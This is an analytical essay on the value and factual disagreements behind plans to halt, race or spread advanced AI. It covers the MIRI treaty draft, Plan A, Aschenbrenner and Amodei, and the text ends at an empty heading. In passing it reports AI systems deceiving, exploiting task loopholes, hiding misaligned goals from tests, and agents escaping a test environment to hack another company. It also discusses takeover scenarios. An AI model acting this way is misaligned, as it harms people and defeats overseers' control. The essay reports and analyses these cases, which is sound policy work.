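# Value disagreements behind plans to halt, race or diffuse advanced AI

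## Plans, beliefs and values: what the question is

A transition plan is a published proposal for how the world should get from today's AI to superintelligence, or avoid building it. Researchers, company heads and campaigners have written many of these in recent years, and the plans contradict each other. Some would stop the most advanced AI work by treaty, some would have the United States finish it first, and some would let the technology spread and deal with the harms as they arise. People who compare the plans usually attribute the contradictions to different forecasts, but the plans also rest on judgements about what matters. How much of the disagreement those judgements explain is an open question.

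Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, though some writers reserve the word for AI that outthinks all of humanity combined. Nobody has built either kind yet.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend. It is hard because nobody writes a modern system's aims in code. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the system performs well, and engineers cannot read its goals off those numbers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

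Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second category includes futures where people survive under a tyranny that never ends or under AI systems they cannot remove.

### Three families of plan

A halt plan stops or drastically slows frontier AI by enforceable agreement until developers can build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted such an agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations, monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

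Under a race plan, a chosen country or coalition reaches the most capable AI first and keeps its lead, either at full speed or with limits. The plan rests on the belief that the first country to get there gains irreversible dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies this belief as one motive for the Biden administration's controls on chip exports to China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States and its allies to win the race and then offer everyone else a settlement from a position of overwhelming strength.

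A diffusion plan lets AI spread widely and relies on adaptation, competition and defences. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's effects to unfold over decades and would put policy effort into resilience, according to dkalish's summary in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also favours diffusion, though his forecast is nearly the opposite. He expects superintelligence, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) presents him as the advocate of giving it to everybody, so that a handful of companies and governments cannot control the future.

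Real plans mix the families, so the family names are best read as directions, and an author may lean in two of them. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can delay superintelligence to 2040 but cannot prevent it for good. "We're not exactly de-growthers," its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests and tighter chip controls against China. Sam Altman of OpenAI backs investment in open AI while urging the White House to build tools that could slow development in an emergency. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) points out that the slow-down story and the race story imply conflicting policies, yet many of the big players want to believe both.

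### What a crux is, and what the crux lists leave out

A crux is a belief that another belief depends on. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques in workshops, built a method of arguing on this idea. Suppose two people disagree about whether middle-school pupils should wear uniforms. They look for a second claim they disagree about, where whichever of them turned out to be wrong would also change their mind about uniforms. The claim might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. They can then test it by looking at some schools.

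An empirical crux is a factual belief or forecast that would change someone's preferred transition plan if it changed. A value crux is a judgement about what matters, and how much, that would change their preferred plan even if all their factual beliefs stayed the same. CFAR advises people to talk about what they could observe and to avoid talking about what is good or bad, which steers them towards empirical cruxes. This is sensible when people disagree about facts, but it also excludes value cruxes before anyone has looked for them.

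Published lists of AI cruxes show the effect. The 2024 forum post *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* builds it into the definition of a crux, which is a proposition that would move your probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by at least 5%, and that you think has at least a 5% chance of being true and a 5% chance of being false. Deciding that extinction is twice as bad as you had thought doesn't change that probability, so hardly any value judgement can qualify. The post's examples are questions such as when human-level AI will arrive, whether AI systems will tend to seek power, and whether the world could agree on a pause after a clear enough signal.

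Other lists also focus on beliefs, even without such a definition. An undated wiki page, *List of disagreements in AI safety*, has dozens of entries on timelines, the probability of doom, the speed of AI's takeoff and the merits of particular research programmes. One entry, on how much weight to give the "asymmetry of risks", is close to a value question, but the page doesn't explain it. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, Toner (2025) picked three debates that underlie AI policy: how far the present kind of model can go, how much AI can improve AI, and whether future systems will still be tools. She deliberately chose technical debates and set aside what anyone should do about the answers.

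When values do appear, they tend to get little space. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opens *The Crux List* (2023) by asking what people care about, whether a permanent dictatorship would count as a catastrophe, whether a slow, voluntary and pleasant extinction would, and whether AI systems could carry the value of the future in humanity's place. But he tells readers who only want to know what will happen that they can skip those sections, and nearly all of the hundreds of questions that follow are predictive or technical. Another forum post, *Some "meta-cruxes" for AI x-risk debates*, lists four deep sources of disagreement. Three concern how to form beliefs. The fourth is risk tolerance, which gets one short paragraph and a guess that people worried about AI are more risk-averse than those who want to proceed at full speed.

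The Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* (2026) goes further than most, with a long discussion of precaution versus trial and error. But it does not cover how much weight to give people not yet born, what citizens owe foreigners, or whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity.

Perhaps the lists focus on forecasts because differing forecasts explain most of the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a quantitative study of opposed conclusions about AI risk, partly supports this. But a list that omits values cannot show whether forecasts explain more of the disagreement than values do.

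The academic literature has a sorting with the same slant. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), divide expert opinion by prediction:

- The dominance doctrine predicts that the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to neutralise every rival's defences cheaply.
- The extinction doctrine predicts that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and die out or lose its power for good.
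- The replacement doctrine predicts that AI will take over much human work while leaving states and economies recognisable.

The first two agree on how powerful the technology will be and roughly how soon it will come, but they disagree on whether its operators can keep it under control.

The doctrines correspond loosely to racing, halting and diffusing, and Amadori and colleagues expect the different predictions to produce different policies. But getting from a prediction to a policy also requires a value premise. Someone could fully accept the dominance prediction, care equally about people on both sides of the Pacific, and conclude that no country should be allowed to win. Someone else could accept the extinction prediction, regard AI as a worthy successor to humanity, and see no reason to stop. Actual people also don't fit neatly into the three doctrines. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge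 that many experts hedge across them, and they cite Amodei under all three.

### Probability times weight

A minimal model of choice keeps the two ingredients apart. Take every outcome a plan might lead to, multiply the probability of that outcome by its weight, and add up the results:

score(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × W(outcome)

The probabilities are beliefs and the weights are values. The best plan is the one with the highest score.

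Suppose Ana and Ben both think building superintelligence soon carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a 90% chance of going well. Both also think a halt would hold and leave the world much as it is. The world as it is gets a weight of 0, and a good superintelligence gets a weight of 1. Ana and Ben differ only in how bad they think catastrophe is compared with the gain from a good superintelligence.

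| | Probability (both) | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build: goes well | 90% | +1 | +1 |
| Build: catastrophe | 10% | −99 | −2.33 |
| Halt: world as it is | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| **Score of building** | | **−9.0** | **+0.67** |
| **Score of halting** | | **0** | **0** |

Ana would halt and Ben would build, even though they share the same estimate of the risk. If p is the probability of catastrophe and L is the size of the loss, measured in units of the gain, then building is worth the risk when (1 − p) is greater than p × L, or equivalently when p is below 1/(1 + L). That threshold is the risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which someone would still go ahead with advanced AI. Ana's is 1% and Ben's is 30%. Between those cutoffs, they can agree on every fact and still want opposite plans, so new evidence about AI will bring them to the same plan only if it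 moves their shared estimate below 1% or above 30%.

There seems to be a real pair like this. Scher and colleagues write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable." Amodei, who runs one of the leading labs, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%. But the resemblance may mislead, because the head of a lab can believe that others will carry on if he stops, so stopping would not bring the risk down to zero. Elon Musk has given roughly that reason for taking part.

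The model can include the probability of catastrophe under a halt, q. Building now is then better when (1 − p) is greater than (p − q) × L. With the risk of building, p, still at 10%, Ana would build if she thought q was above about 9.1%, even though her values had not changed. The forum post *Foundational Beliefs* starts from the premise that every feasible plan carries a significant risk of extinction, so the task is to pick the least bad one. If that is right, the argument has to rest on comparing plans, and a cutoff for one plan alone is of little use.

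Some moral views don't fit the weighted-sum model well. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Cibralic (2026) argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies are permissible at all, and that leaders may trade off their own citizens' interests only within that limit. A weighted sum can imitate this rule by giving such risk an enormous weight, but a person who holds the rule would not describe it as a weight.

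### Holding beliefs fixed

Holding beliefs fixed means supposing that two people assign the same probability to every outcome under every plan, then asking which plan each prefers. If they now agree, their dispute was empirical; otherwise, at least one value disagreement remains. Agreeing on "p(doom)", a person's probability of AI catastrophe, is far from enough, because two people can share that number and still disagree about whether a treaty would survive cheating or how much good a successful superintelligence would do.

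The test is hard to run because people do not label their beliefs and values correctly, and what they state as a value can depend on a forecast. Suppose a third person, Carla, weighs outcomes exactly as Ana does but thinks a halt would end in catastrophe 29% of the time anyway. Her risk cutoff is 30%, the same as Ben's, and in conversation the two would sound alike. If someone persuaded her that halts are safe, her cutoff would drop to 1%, while Ben's would stay at 30%.

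The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* lists "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among its enemies, which reads like a clash of values. Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* instead traces the dispute to different expectations, saying that opponents of regulation generally think AI will not be that big a deal, while people who want safety measures think it soon could be. This is probably true of many of them, but it is less convincing for Andreessen's circle, some of whom treat faster technological progress as a moral imperative, according to the Cosmos Institute.

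A stated forecast can also hide a value judgment. Estimating the probability of catastrophe requires deciding what counts as one, and Mowshowitz reports strong disagreement over most of the twenty concrete scenarios in one online discussion. Two people might both expect a future in which AI systems run everything and humans live comfortably but hold no power. If only one of them considers that future doom, that person might report an 80% probability of doom and the other 5%, and their disagreement about values would look like a disagreement about what will happen.

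Arguments for racing can work in a similar way. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes a school of thought in which Americans need not ask how their values bear on AI strategy, because those values will spread on their own once the United States has a decisive lead. This prediction about influence is a reason to race only for someone who already thinks spreading those values is worth the danger.

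Scher and colleagues, who favour a halt, call their case for banning some research primarily descriptive. They argue that anyone who wants to stop superintelligence must stop the research aimed at it. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle whether superintelligence should be stopped if doing so restricts some scientists' freedom. They rely on their judgement about the 10% to answer that question.

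### Five value questions

The first value question is how large a risk of extinction anyone may accept for the sake of what advanced AI could bring.

The second is whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, people should judge choices by their effects on those who already exist or will exist whatever is chosen. On an impersonal view, the good lives of people who might never exist also count. Extinction is terrible on both views because it would kill everyone alive. On the impersonal view, it would also prevent all the good lives that would have followed, which can make L in the model vastly larger. If a halt lasts thirty years, many people now living will die before any AI-made medicine reaches them, and that loss is a much larger share of the total on a person-affecting view.

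The third question is how much liberty people may give up to prevent a catastrophe. The MIRI proposal, for example, would forbid anyone from keeping more than about sixteen top-grade AI chips outside a monitored facility.

The fourth is what a government owes foreigners when its own citizens' safety or advantage is at stake. Cibralic describes national leaders as facing a conflict between a special duty to protect their own people and a general duty to prevent grave harm to anyone.

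The fifth question is whether AI succession, a future in which AI systems replace humans as the main inhabitants or rulers of the world, could ever be acceptable. For someone who answers yes, some of the outcomes that a halt plan is meant to prevent would no longer count as bad. Many people are unsure how to answer any of the five questions, which philosophers call moral uncertainty, but they still have to favour some plan.

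## The case for halting or greatly slowing AI

People who want to halt AI usually start from a forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, put theirs in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Scher and colleagues quote it, the claim covers any superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI. That condition gives a reason to wait until the techniques and the understanding are much better, but it leaves open what people should do after that.

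### Why they expect extinction

Because developers train models instead of writing their goals by hand, nobody can be confident what a model will do in situations unlike its training. Scher and colleagues, who work at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute and argue similarly, infer from developers' continuing failures at much easier problems that alignment is going badly. Companies try to stop their models from answering dangerous requests, but users keep finding wordings that get round the restrictions. Companies also train models not to lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks, but the models still do both.

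A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI. It might also kill them as a side effect of pursuing goals that have nothing to do with human survival.

Developers may also get only one attempt. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo says a clever system with bad goals might realise that its developers would object and hide those goals until it no longer needed to, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. He also points to an incident that month in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence that labs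 cannot reliably control their current systems, but weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction, since people discovered what the agents had done and could respond.

Scher and colleagues claim less than the book does. They believe developers are not on track to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives, but they do not try to prove this fully, because they think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. A reader with a much milder forecast can therefore accept their conclusion, but the argument then depends more on values.

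### What the MIRI draft would stop, and until when

The draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the agreement sets low limits on training. Its ban on training runs above 10^24 operations would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but developers could add no more than 10^23 operations of further training to them. Companies could also continue building narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

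The authors call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but they think a long halt would fail without them. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for ten years, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 2 × 10^19, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

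The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it:

- alignment researchers have a record, over years, of solving the problems they set out to solve;
- experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- governments have strong controls against misuse and proliferation;
- a cautious AI project exists that the whole world can monitor.

World leaders could add others, such as a plan for mass unemployment. An executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, would make the decision, and either country could block a change. The authors think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. If alignment turned out to be easy, the council could end the halt early.

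Supporters of a halt admit that it would give up useful AI, cost industry a lot of money and end America's lead. It would also give governments new surveillance powers and the authority to attack data centres as a last resort.

### Plan A: superintelligence in 2040

The AI Futures Project calls shutting down AI development Plan S, and the MIRI draft is a plan of that kind. The AI Futures Project's own proposal, Plan A, would let development continue. In its *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project presents this as what should happen, but puts the chance that governments will do anything like it at 5 to 20%.

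Plan A mainly bans an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and very quickly make each other more capable. In the scenario, development stops for about six months in 2029 while the two countries set up ways to check on each other. It then resumes under a ceiling on capabilities that the countries raise together. AI companies must publish their research so other companies and countries can catch up and outsiders can look for dangerous work.

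Under Plan A, development stops again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems roughly match the best human experts. Companies then put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment under tight security. The pause ends once the systems solve it and can continue indefinitely if they never do, so 2040 is an estimate of when they might succeed. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that he would wait until 2100 if trustworthy AI systems reported in 2040 that they needed that long to make superintelligence safe.

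Life would still change quickly during this slowdown. In the AI Futures Project's economic model, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of roughly 70% a year, even though governments limit growth to one doubling a year. No large economy has ever sustained growth close to that rate. By 2036 or 2037 in this scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and most people live on a dividend from the AI economy. If these forecasts are even partly right, someone who wants the medicines and wealth AI could bring loses much less under Plan A than under a freeze at today's level.

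Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to stop AI completely, most of them about how long an agreement could last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. A country might also hide some of its chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would continue during a halt.

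Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if he became convinced that agreements could hold for decades, that would be a strong argument for something much closer to Plan S. In an online discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project conceded that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A." The disagreement therefore seems to depend on an empirical question, whether agreements can last that long. The two groups also make different guesses about whether AI systems can do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI systems for this research "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes", while Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade.

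They may also differ in values. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments carry out Plan A, above the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. He compares the plan to "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but supports it because he thinks every alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues might agree if they shared his doubts about how long a halt would last.

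### The argument in premises

The two plans share most of an argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence and could succeed within years if nobody stops them. (Factual)
2. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and researchers will probably not find out in time. (Factual)
3. A misaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone or take away humanity's power for good. (Factual)
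4. An international agreement could hold long enough for researchers to reduce the danger a great deal. (Factual)
5. Getting the benefits of superintelligence sooner is not worth that much risk to everyone alive. (Evaluative)
6. Reducing the risk is worth what the agreement would cost in money, freedom and national advantage. (Evaluative)

It follows that governments should halt AI or slow it greatly. How much they should slow it depends on premises 2 and 4, which MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree about.

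Premise 4 is probably the weakest of the factual premises. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. A pause by the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless the two countries enforced it on the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the will to do this yet, but expect them to find it once leaders understand the danger.

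Scher and colleagues support premise 5 with an appeal to consistency. Governments already impose strict safety rules on nuclear power and other industries, where the dangers are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a good argument against treating a 10% risk of extinction casually, but a weaker one for a ban, because governments that regulate nuclear power strictly often still allow it, and they consider its benefits when setting the rules.

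### If the risk is 95%, 20% or 2%

Ana and Ben, the two imaginary people from the previous section, show how strongly support for a halt can depend on the forecast. Ana's risk cutoff is 1% and Ben's is 30%. If a halt is perfectly safe and permanent, each of them supports it whenever the risk of building superintelligence is above their cutoff. At 95% both want a halt, while at 20% or 2% only Ana does.

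But the MIRI draft and Plan A are both meant to end. Suppose a delay removed the risk completely and cost some share of the gain, because people would die or stay poor while they waited. Someone should then accept the delay if

share of the gain lost < risk of building now ÷ risk cutoff

| Risk of building now | Permanent ban: Ana | Permanent ban: Ben | Most that Ben would give up for a safe delay |
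|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Yes | Yes | All of the gain |
| 20% | Yes | No | 67% of the gain |
| 2% | Yes | No | 7% of the gain |

A delay can therefore be justified at much lower risks than a permanent ban, even to someone as willing to gamble as Ben. He would accept a delay that required fairly large sacrifices if the risk were 20%, but only small ones if it were 2%. In the second case, he might reasonably doubt that a worldwide agreement policed by rival powers would require so little.

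A halt's own risks change the result most when the risk from building superintelligence is low. If building it had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, even Ana would stop supporting a permanent ban once she thought the ban had more than about a 1% chance of causing one, perhaps through a war over enforcement or a dictatorship. If building it had a 20% chance, she would support the ban until its own risk reached about 19%.

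Another comparison uses Kokotajlo's figures for the risk that AI systems turn on people. He thinks this is more likely than not under current conditions, so we can put the risk at 50% for building now, and at 15% under Plan A. If we ignore what is lost by waiting, building now scores −49 for Ana and −0.67 for Ben, while Plan A scores −14 for Ana and +0.5 for Ben. Both therefore prefer Plan A to building now. A permanent ban that is sure to hold scores 0, so Ana would choose it over Plan A and Ben would not.

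If superintelligence has a 95% chance of killing everyone, the case for halting it needs hardly any values beyond the wish to stay alive. A healthy person who cared about nobody else would still refuse that risk, and so would a president who cared only about Americans, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill them along with everyone else. If the book is right and death is certain, there is no gain to weigh against the loss. A few people might still accept the risk, such as someone who is already dying or someone who would be glad to see AI replace humanity.

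At 20%, it is less clear what someone who wants to stay alive should favor. A young person would probably want to wait, but an old person may live to benefit from AI-made medicine only if it comes soon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument against Yudkowsky and Soares. At 2%, the decision depends heavily on how much weight people give to their own survival, other people's survival and possible future lives.

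### The values the authors state

Arguments for halting or greatly slowing AI most often appeal to caution about irreversible loss. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted terrorism or economic collapse, terrible as they would be, but could never undo losing power to a superintelligence. For this reason they would stop early, even though this would ban some harmless systems, and write that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Kokotajlo also wants progress that people can reverse. His design for Plan A reflects this, since governments can destroy data centres if an agreement fails, but nobody can undo the discovery of an algorithm.

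Advocates of a halt or slowdown also object to a few people taking risks with everyone's lives. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in". Their own suggested conditions for lifting the halt include scientific consensus but no test of public consent, and two governments would decide for the world. Plan A's main safeguard is openness. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people deserve to know exactly what values companies put into their AI systems. But people who know about a risk have not necessarily agreed to it, and many of those exposed to Plan A's 15% risk would have no say in it.

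Later generations get less attention in these arguments than one might expect. The preamble to the MIRI draft warns of the death of all people and "the end to all human endeavor", and the second phrase implies that more would be lost than the lives of people now alive. Plan A looks much further ahead, to humanity settling other galaxies, though Astral Codex Ten reports that this was moved to an epilogue so that officials in Washington would take the rest seriously. If the risk from AI is high, neither argument depends on counting people not yet born.

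Both groups want humans to decide what happens to the world, but under Plan A humans eventually give up some powers. By about 2040, once people are very sure that AI systems are aligned, they give those systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that no leader can launch the weapons in a coup. Human governments still make ordinary policy. Kokotajlo says the ending frightened many readers. Someone could agree with every forecast in the scenario and still reject that handover.

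### If the agreement breaks down

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, supports slowing down but thinks Plan A could make a later race much more dangerous. Under the plan, governments hold back new algorithms while companies go on building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* works out what would follow if the agreement then collapsed:

- Total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.
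- On the AI Futures Project's own estimate, every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.
- A collapse in 2033 would therefore make the explosion about 25 times faster, and a collapse in 2040 about 600 times faster.

An explosion that would have taken a year could then take two weeks, or less than a day. These estimates may overstate the speed-up, because some experiments take a week however many chips are available. But even a much smaller speed-up would leave people little time to notice a mistake. It would also tempt governments to cheat, since a country that started in secret might win before anyone could react.

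The AI Futures Project knew about this problem and proposes letting each side destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement fails. Davidson doubts that governments would do it. The fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear attacks might also prevent a country from punishing a cheat, because the punishing country would lose its own data centres in return, and by then much of its economy would depend on them.

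Kokotajlo replies that destroying the data centres should be very costly, so that governments do it only when they are terrified. If they aren't frightened enough to act, he argues, it is probably because the evidence suggests the danger is fairly low. He admits that governments could be wrong, and he thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous system. Even then, he thinks, the world would have had several more years of safety research than without the agreement. This is a fair defence of an agreement, but it doesn't show that companies should be adding chips in the meantime.

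He has separate reasons for wanting the chips. Researchers might need them to run AI systems in safer but less efficient ways, such as with reasoning that humans can read. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to break alignment methods than larger versions of familiar ones. Davidson would instead start by banning new data centres and letting algorithms improve slowly, because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with that version too.

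The MIRI draft has a milder form of the problem. It leaves existing chips in place, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might then build superintelligence quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, starting again might take a decade or more. The draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI.

Davidson's objection is factual: he accepts that extinction is worth great efforts to avoid, but disputes whether Plan A would avoid it. His conclusion also depends on how high the risk is without the plan. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a failed agreement that speeds it up changes little, but if the risk is 10%, such a failure could make it much worse. Even whether leaders would sacrifice their economies to stop a cheat is a factual question for anyone choosing between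 the plans, who has to predict what those leaders will do. Values matter more to his other worry, that a broken agreement could leave China stronger and lead to a single global dictatorship. How much that should count against Plan A depends partly on how bad one thinks such a dictatorship would be compared with extinction.

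## The case for reaching advanced AI first

Supporters of a race plan share Davidson's fear of a dominant China. They expect someone to build superintelligence soon, whatever treaties governments sign, and would rather it were the United States and its allies. Some want to go at full speed, while Amodei wants to keep the lead but give up part of it to allow time for safety work. He therefore disagrees with both the White House and supporters of a halt.

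### Aschenbrenner's early statement

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays from June 2024. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies, which might make ten years' progress in algorithms in a year or less and take AI far beyond human ability.

This forecast explains why Aschenbrenner cared so much about who would be first. A country that is a year behind normally gets the same technology a year later, but if ten years of progress happen in one, it may face an opponent a decade ahead. He pointed to the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition, with much newer weapons, destroyed Iraq's army and lost few soldiers. He thought superintelligence could give an even bigger advantage, possibly enough to disable an enemy's nuclear weapons.

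He was especially afraid of a dictatorship winning the race. Dictators today need soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders, but robots would obey. AI could also check every citizen for disloyalty, so the regime might never fall. He also warned that American labs guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them.

Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, also took the danger of losing control of AI seriously. He argued that a large lead makes this danger easier to handle, because a country two years ahead can spend some months on alignment at the most dangerous point and stay ahead, while a country two months ahead would lose its lead. It is less clear that the leader would slow down, because it would seem to be giving up the most progress just when AI was improving fastest.

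### Official policy in the United States

The Trump administration made "global dominance" in AI an official goal in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It proposed to cut regulation and approve data centres faster. Its reasoning was more commercial than Aschenbrenner's. It expected the country with the largest AI industry to set the world's standards, and to gain economically and militarily as a result. It therefore wanted to sell American chips, models and software to allies as a package, and it encouraged companies to release models that anyone can download, two ideas that also belong in a diffusion plan. The administration also promised to enforce chip export controls against rivals more strictly and to test advanced models for national-security risks.

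On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters that he still wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also argued that winning would help with the risks of AI. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump wants minimal regulation and that Congress is too divided to pass any.

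The main new measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the end of September. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The accord also refers vaguely to future laws. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI", so the accord's title seems to cover AI in general. Amodei signed, but told reporters the accord was only "a start".

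### Amodei's race with limits

In January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued for stronger export controls to protect the American lead in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in The Wall Street Journal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei still wanted to protect that lead but asked companies to improve their models more slowly.

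He gave two reasons for the change. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

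Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Every leading company gives outside evaluators the access that employees have, so that they can check training as well as finished models.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

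*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put evaluators inside the companies, pace the frontier, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (Radar Digital, 2026) puts the proposed legal limit at 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. It has started working with embedded evaluators and delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that period may grow (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*).

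A wait of this kind limits the feedback loop however good AI becomes at research. Even if AI systems did all the other work instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds of improvement a year. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow 26, so it is probably too short to slow the loop much. Amodei presents the company's actions as first steps and as a way to show that it believes in the principles.

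Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. His proposal is therefore a race plan, but a limited one. A country can keep its lead by going faster or by holding its rivals back, and he relies heavily on the second. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he published in June 2026, calls for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. Anthropic likewise says the task now is largely to avoid squandering democracies' existing advantage in computing power.

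| | Full-speed race | Race with limits | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the United States stays ahead | Mainly by building faster | Mainly by denying rivals chips | It gives up its lead |
| If safety work falls behind | Companies carry on | Companies slow down | Companies have already stopped |
| Who checks the companies | Mostly the companies themselves | Outside evaluators, backed by law | Governments |
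| An agreement with China | Optional | Useful, but chip controls stay | Essential |

Amodei's claim that the United States would keep its lead under coordinated pacing is hard to reconcile with the amount of time he hopes to gain. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would lose its lead in around six months. Amodei wants to slow progress rather than pause it, so the lead would shrink less quickly, but delaying dangerous capabilities by a year or two could still use up all of it. His plan therefore works only if chip controls slow China by a similar amount or China agrees to slow down too.

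Amodei also argues for keeping his own company near the front, an argument he calls the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. He says this works best for the leading company, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws others into racing towards superintelligence while the safety standard it sets is still "woefully inadequate". If he is right about the standard, getting other companies to copy it faster does not help enough.

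### What the argument assumes

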